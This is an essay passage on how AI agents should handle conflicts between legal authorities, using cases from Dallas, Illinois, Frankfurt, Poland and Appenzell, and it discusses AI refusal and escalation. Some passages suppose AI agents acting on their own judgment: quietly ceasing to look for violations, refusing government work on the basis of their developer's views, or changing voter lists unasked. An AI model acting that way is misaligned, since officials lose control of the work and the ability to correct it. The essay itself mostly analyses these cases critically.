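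Software can also check whether rules at one level breach more abstract rules at a higher level. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) describes a formal system that does this using statements of the form "A counts as B in context C". Suppose storing a list of someone's phone calls counts as processing personal data, and a higher rule forbids processing personal data without consent. The system can then work out that a national rule ordering phone companies to store the lists without consent breaches the higher rule. It can also find the smallest changes to the lower rules that would make them comply. King tested the system on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive and a set of data retention regulations.

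King's system is given the order of the levels in advance, and King expects it to make judgments predictable only if everyone shares the same legal rules. The Court of Justice struck down the real directive in 2014 because it interfered with privacy more than was necessary, and a program could apply that test only after someone had judged what was necessary. A program would also reproduce the conclusion of whichever court's premises about EU law it was given, and the German constitutional court and the Court of Justice reach opposite conclusions.

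### A building site in Dallas

In 2015 Dallas began requiring builders to give construction workers a ten-minute break every four hours. In 2023 the Texas legislature passed a statute barring cities from regulating several subjects, including work breaks, unless state law allows it. Suppose that in September 2023 the city told its inspectors' AI assistant to find sites without breaks and draft the fines.

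The four questions that any rule for dividing authority must answer seem easy here. The city acted first, but Texas courts would not defer much to it, because the Texas constitution forbids city ordinances that conflict with state statutes. The state's rule therefore prevails, and Texas judges decide how far the state's power over its cities extends.

In the actual dispute, an assistant could have found legal support for either side for nearly two years. Houston had sued, and on 30 August 2023 a trial judge declared the statute unconstitutional. The state appealed, and the statute took effect two days after the ruling. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the ruling because the cities lacked standing to sue.

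Subsidiarity would have made its answer worse. Dallas can regulate breaks on its own building sites, so an assistant that applied the principle would have favoured the ordinance, even though Texas law does not make the state's power depend on whether a city can do the job. A rights floor is useful because courts have set it. One could argue that breaks belong to that floor, since heat can kill construction workers, but an assistant that raised it according to its own view of the danger would be making law.

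The sensible course was to tell the city's lawyers about the conflict and let them decide whether to issue fines. In the meantime, the assistant could have kept recording the sites, because the city could delete a record more easily than it could undo a fine. It should not have quietly stopped looking for violations, because that would have decided the dispute in the state's favour without anyone at the city knowing.

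### A hiring agent in Chicago

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and barred uses that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework, and singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. Suppose a company in Chicago uses an AI agent to screen applicants and would prefer to follow the president's policy.

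Illinois may act first on employment unless a valid federal law displaces the state's law. Federal law prevails in a true conflict, but federal courts review whether it displaces state law, and the US Supreme Court has the final say. A president's policy alone cannot displace a state statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held six to three that neither a judgment of the International Court of Justice nor a memorandum from President George W. Bush could override a Texas limit on repeated appeals, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

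The agent therefore has to check whether a federal statute or a valid federal agency rule displaces the Illinois law, and whether a court has suspended it. If none of these applies, the company must obey the Illinois law. A model that relies on its training data may be months out of date on all three. It may also have seen far more news about the president's opposition to state laws than explanations of the legal effect of that opposition.

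The company can probably avoid a conflict anyway. The executive order does not forbid the company from disclosing that it uses AI. If the agent's use of postcodes disadvantages Black applicants, the company can remove postcodes from the screening, but a 1991 federal statute forbids it from adding points to some applicants' test scores because of their race. An agent that began by ranking Illinois against the federal government would miss this lawful way to satisfy both.

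### A bond order in Frankfurt

Suppose the European Central Bank had not provided the justification the German constitutional court wanted in *Weiss* by the court's deadline of 5 August 2020, and an AI agent at the Bundesbank had instructions to buy €100 million of bonds the next morning.

The European Central Bank had acted first, but the German court and the Court of Justice gave different answers to the other three questions.

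Even by doing nothing, the agent would take a side, because waiting would carry out the German court's order, while buying the bonds would follow the Court of Justice. An hour's pause while the Bundesbank's board decided would matter little in a programme of more than €2 trillion, but a pause of several months would amount to enforcing the German judgment. The agent could do more good before the deadline, by warning the board that the instruction was about to become unlawful under one of the two rulings. It could also have helped draft the assessment that ended the real dispute.

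### The doctrines as ranking rules

The three cases suggest that an agent needs a doctrine that gives an answer, a way to find out the facts on which the answer depends, and somebody who can correct its mistakes.

| Doctrine | Does it give an answer? | Could an AI know the inputs? | Who would correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of appreciation | A range of acceptable answers | Other states' laws, but not how much each factor weighs | The Strasbourg court, often years later |
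| Catholic subsidiarity | Yes, once someone judges that the smaller body cannot cope | Partly | Often nobody outside the larger body |
| EU subsidiarity | Seldom a decisive one | Only as forecasts | The Court of Justice, which usually defers to lawmakers |
| Decentralization theorem | Yes, as a total of gains and losses | It could estimate them | Voters, at a later election |
| Central guarantee of rights | Yes, where courts have ruled | Mostly, from published judgments | Higher courts |
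| Taking turns | Yes, on who goes first | Remedies on paper, but less often in practice | The court whose turn comes next |
| No agreed final judge | No | The competing claims, but no ranking | Nobody whom both sides accept |

A central guarantee of rights and turn-taking would work best for an AI because courts have already done much of the work and published the results. The margin of appreciation would work less well, even though an AI could compare the laws of 46 states much faster than the Strasbourg court's researchers can. In *A, B and C v. Ireland*, the judges already had a count of abortion laws, and a faster count would not have helped them decide which question to ask.

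The economic theory raises a different problem, because an AI that gives the centre better information might remove a town's main argument for deciding for itself. In Faguet's model, the centre provides services at lower cost but knows less about what citizens want. If the centre can provide a service at 80 per cent of the local cost and judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, citizens prefer local provision. If an AI raises the centre's accuracy to 90 per cent, they prefer the centre, even though nothing about the town has changed.

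*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical superintelligent AI with binding authority over a limited set of problems. It starts from Follesdal's account of subsidiarity, which contains arguments about effectiveness and self-government. The effectiveness argument usually protects local bodies. But if an AI could do every task better than any human institution, that argument would keep favouring a wider role for the AI, and only the value of self-government would count against it.

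Rost judges that the arrangement fails four of six conditions for acceptable authority, including subsidiarity. The subsidiarity failure looks repairable, since governments could require proof that lower levels cannot do a task, limit the AI's role in proportion to that inability, and guard against gradual expansion of the role. Rost is less hopeful about two other failures, because citizens might be unable to follow the AI's reasons or to challenge its power effectively.

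Pius XI's version of subsidiarity is older and stricter than versions that compare results, and it is safer for limiting an AI's authority. Under his test, a town that runs its library adequately keeps control of it, however capable the AI becomes. The drawback is that some libraries will not be as good as they could have been.

### A reviewer nobody appointed

An AI may lack the authority to apply one of these doctrines even when the doctrine gives the right answer. The European Court of Human Rights can leave a choice to the United Kingdom because the United Kingdom accepted the court's power to overrule it. Granting a margin of appreciation implies the power to withhold it, so an AI that granted one to Dallas would be claiming a power over the city that Dallas had never accepted.

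Courts also work under rules that restrain them. They wait for someone with standing to complain, hear both sides and give reasons, and the loser can often appeal. The assistant in Dallas would hear mainly the Dallas side. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, models were also generally supposed to refuse to argue about how higher-level instructions apply to what they are doing. This is a sensible defence against users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules, but a court hears arguments about how the rules apply before it decides.

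Researchers could test whether a model is biased towards its employer by giving it the same dispute twice, once as the city's assistant and once as the state's. If it ruled for its employer both times, it would be acting as an advocate, whatever doctrine it cited.

A single model also makes the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose the lawyers of 500 cities each have a 10 per cent chance of misreading a new state law, independently of one another. About 50 cities will get it wrong, and the disagreement will probably lead to a lawsuit that settles the question. Now suppose all 500 rely on one model with a 5 per cent chance of error. On average only 25 cities get it wrong, but each time either none of them do or all 500 do. If all 500 do, no city has a different reading that would draw attention to the mistake. Rost has a related worry that seemingly independent checks on a superintelligent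 authority may weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI had already barred models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for people's. But the company that writes a model's chain of command also influences how the model treats conflicting laws, even by leaving the matter open. The company then indirectly acts as a reviewer, though no government appointed it either.

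### What an agent can do without acting as a judge

The best reply to the objection is that clerks also face conflicting orders, and handling them does not make a clerk a judge. A good clerk follows the established hierarchy of courts, refuses a few things no matter who asks, passes disputes to someone who can settle them, and postpones what can wait. An AI agent could do the same. It would be deciding only its own actions, which requires less authority than deciding what Texas or Dallas may do.

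Following the established order of courts would have worked in Illinois, and in Dallas once judges had settled whether the statute was valid. But that order can itself be unjust. After *Ableman v. Booth*, an agent that followed the highest American court would have helped find people who had escaped from slavery. *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* offers a better model because it let states refuse their officers' help as long as they did not obstruct the search. An agent could likewise openly refuse to take part and leave officials to act without it.

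Refusing to help has a larger effect as governments rely more on AI. When several Northern states stopped helping to enforce the fugitive slave law, Congress could appoint federal commissioners instead. If one model did most of a government's paperwork, its refusal could stop a policy. That might be welcome if the policy were the Fugitive Slave Act, but not if it were a tax law that the model's developer disliked. Refusals therefore need to be few and known in advance, and the government needs people who can still do the work.

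The established order can also include a court that falsely claims lawful authority. In 2021, an AI agent in a Polish ministry would have found that the Constitutional Tribunal had the highest national authority on constitutional questions, although the Strasbourg court had held that one of the tribunal's panels was not a lawful court. The agent should report a ruling like Strasbourg's to the people it works for. To disobey the tribunal on its own initiative, it would need to be sure which court was illegitimate, and a government that controlled the agent could give it false information about that too.

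A rights floor is the natural source for the short list of refusals. No court's ruling or minister's order should lead an agent to help with torture, and the main systems agree on this. The floor helps much less where rights conflict or courts disagree. For example, the Strasbourg court and the UN Human Rights Committee disagreed about France's ban on face veils. An agent that drafted fines for the French police could satisfy both by choosing the higher floor only if it refused to apply a law that France's own courts enforce.

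A floor made only of settled rulings also leaves out people whose rights no court has yet recognised. An agent preparing the voter list in Appenzell Innerrhoden would have left out every woman in April 1990 and included them seven months later. In April, it could have pointed out that a lawsuit was coming and that the federal constitution guaranteed equal rights. Adding the women's names unasked would have turned out to be legally correct, but officials could not safely use an agent that changed voter lists whenever it expected a court to agree.

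Referring a dispute to someone who can resolve it respects that limit, but it can overwhelm the people who receive the referrals. If an agent handles 10,000 decisions a day and refers 1 per cent of them, and each referral takes a lawyer an hour, the city needs at least twelve full-time lawyers to handle them. Most of those cases will raise the same legal question, so the agent should refer the question once and hold all the affected cases until it is answered. It must also send the question to an authority that has the power to decide it. The Cadro crucifix case spent more than three years with one that did not.

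Sometimes an agent can report a problem only to the person causing it. The Strasbourg court does not require people to exhaust remedies that don't work in practice, and an agent's route for complaints should work in practice too. If an inspector takes bribes, the city's assistant achieves nothing by reporting this only to the inspector. The city could set up a way to report to its auditor in advance, so that the agent would not have to choose between staying silent and going to the police on its own initiative.

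When competence is contested, holding back works best if the action is hard to reverse and the wait is short, as with the fines in Dallas. It works badly when someone depends on the action. If two countries each insist that the other must pay a sick worker's benefits, an agent that waits for them to agree leaves the worker with nothing, and the country that wrongly refuses saves money for as long as the dispute lasts.

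EU law already has a rule for that situation. While two member states disagree about whose social security law applies, the worker comes provisionally under the law of one of them, normally the state where he works if he works in only one. The states settle what they owe each other afterwards. A clerk can apply this rule before the dispute is resolved, and an AI agent could too. Legislatures could write similar interim rules for conflicts between a city and a state, specifying whose order holds until a court rules. For a conflict like *Weiss*, the German parliament and the EU's lawmakers would first have to agree on a rule, and each would have to accept that the other's court might prevail for a time.
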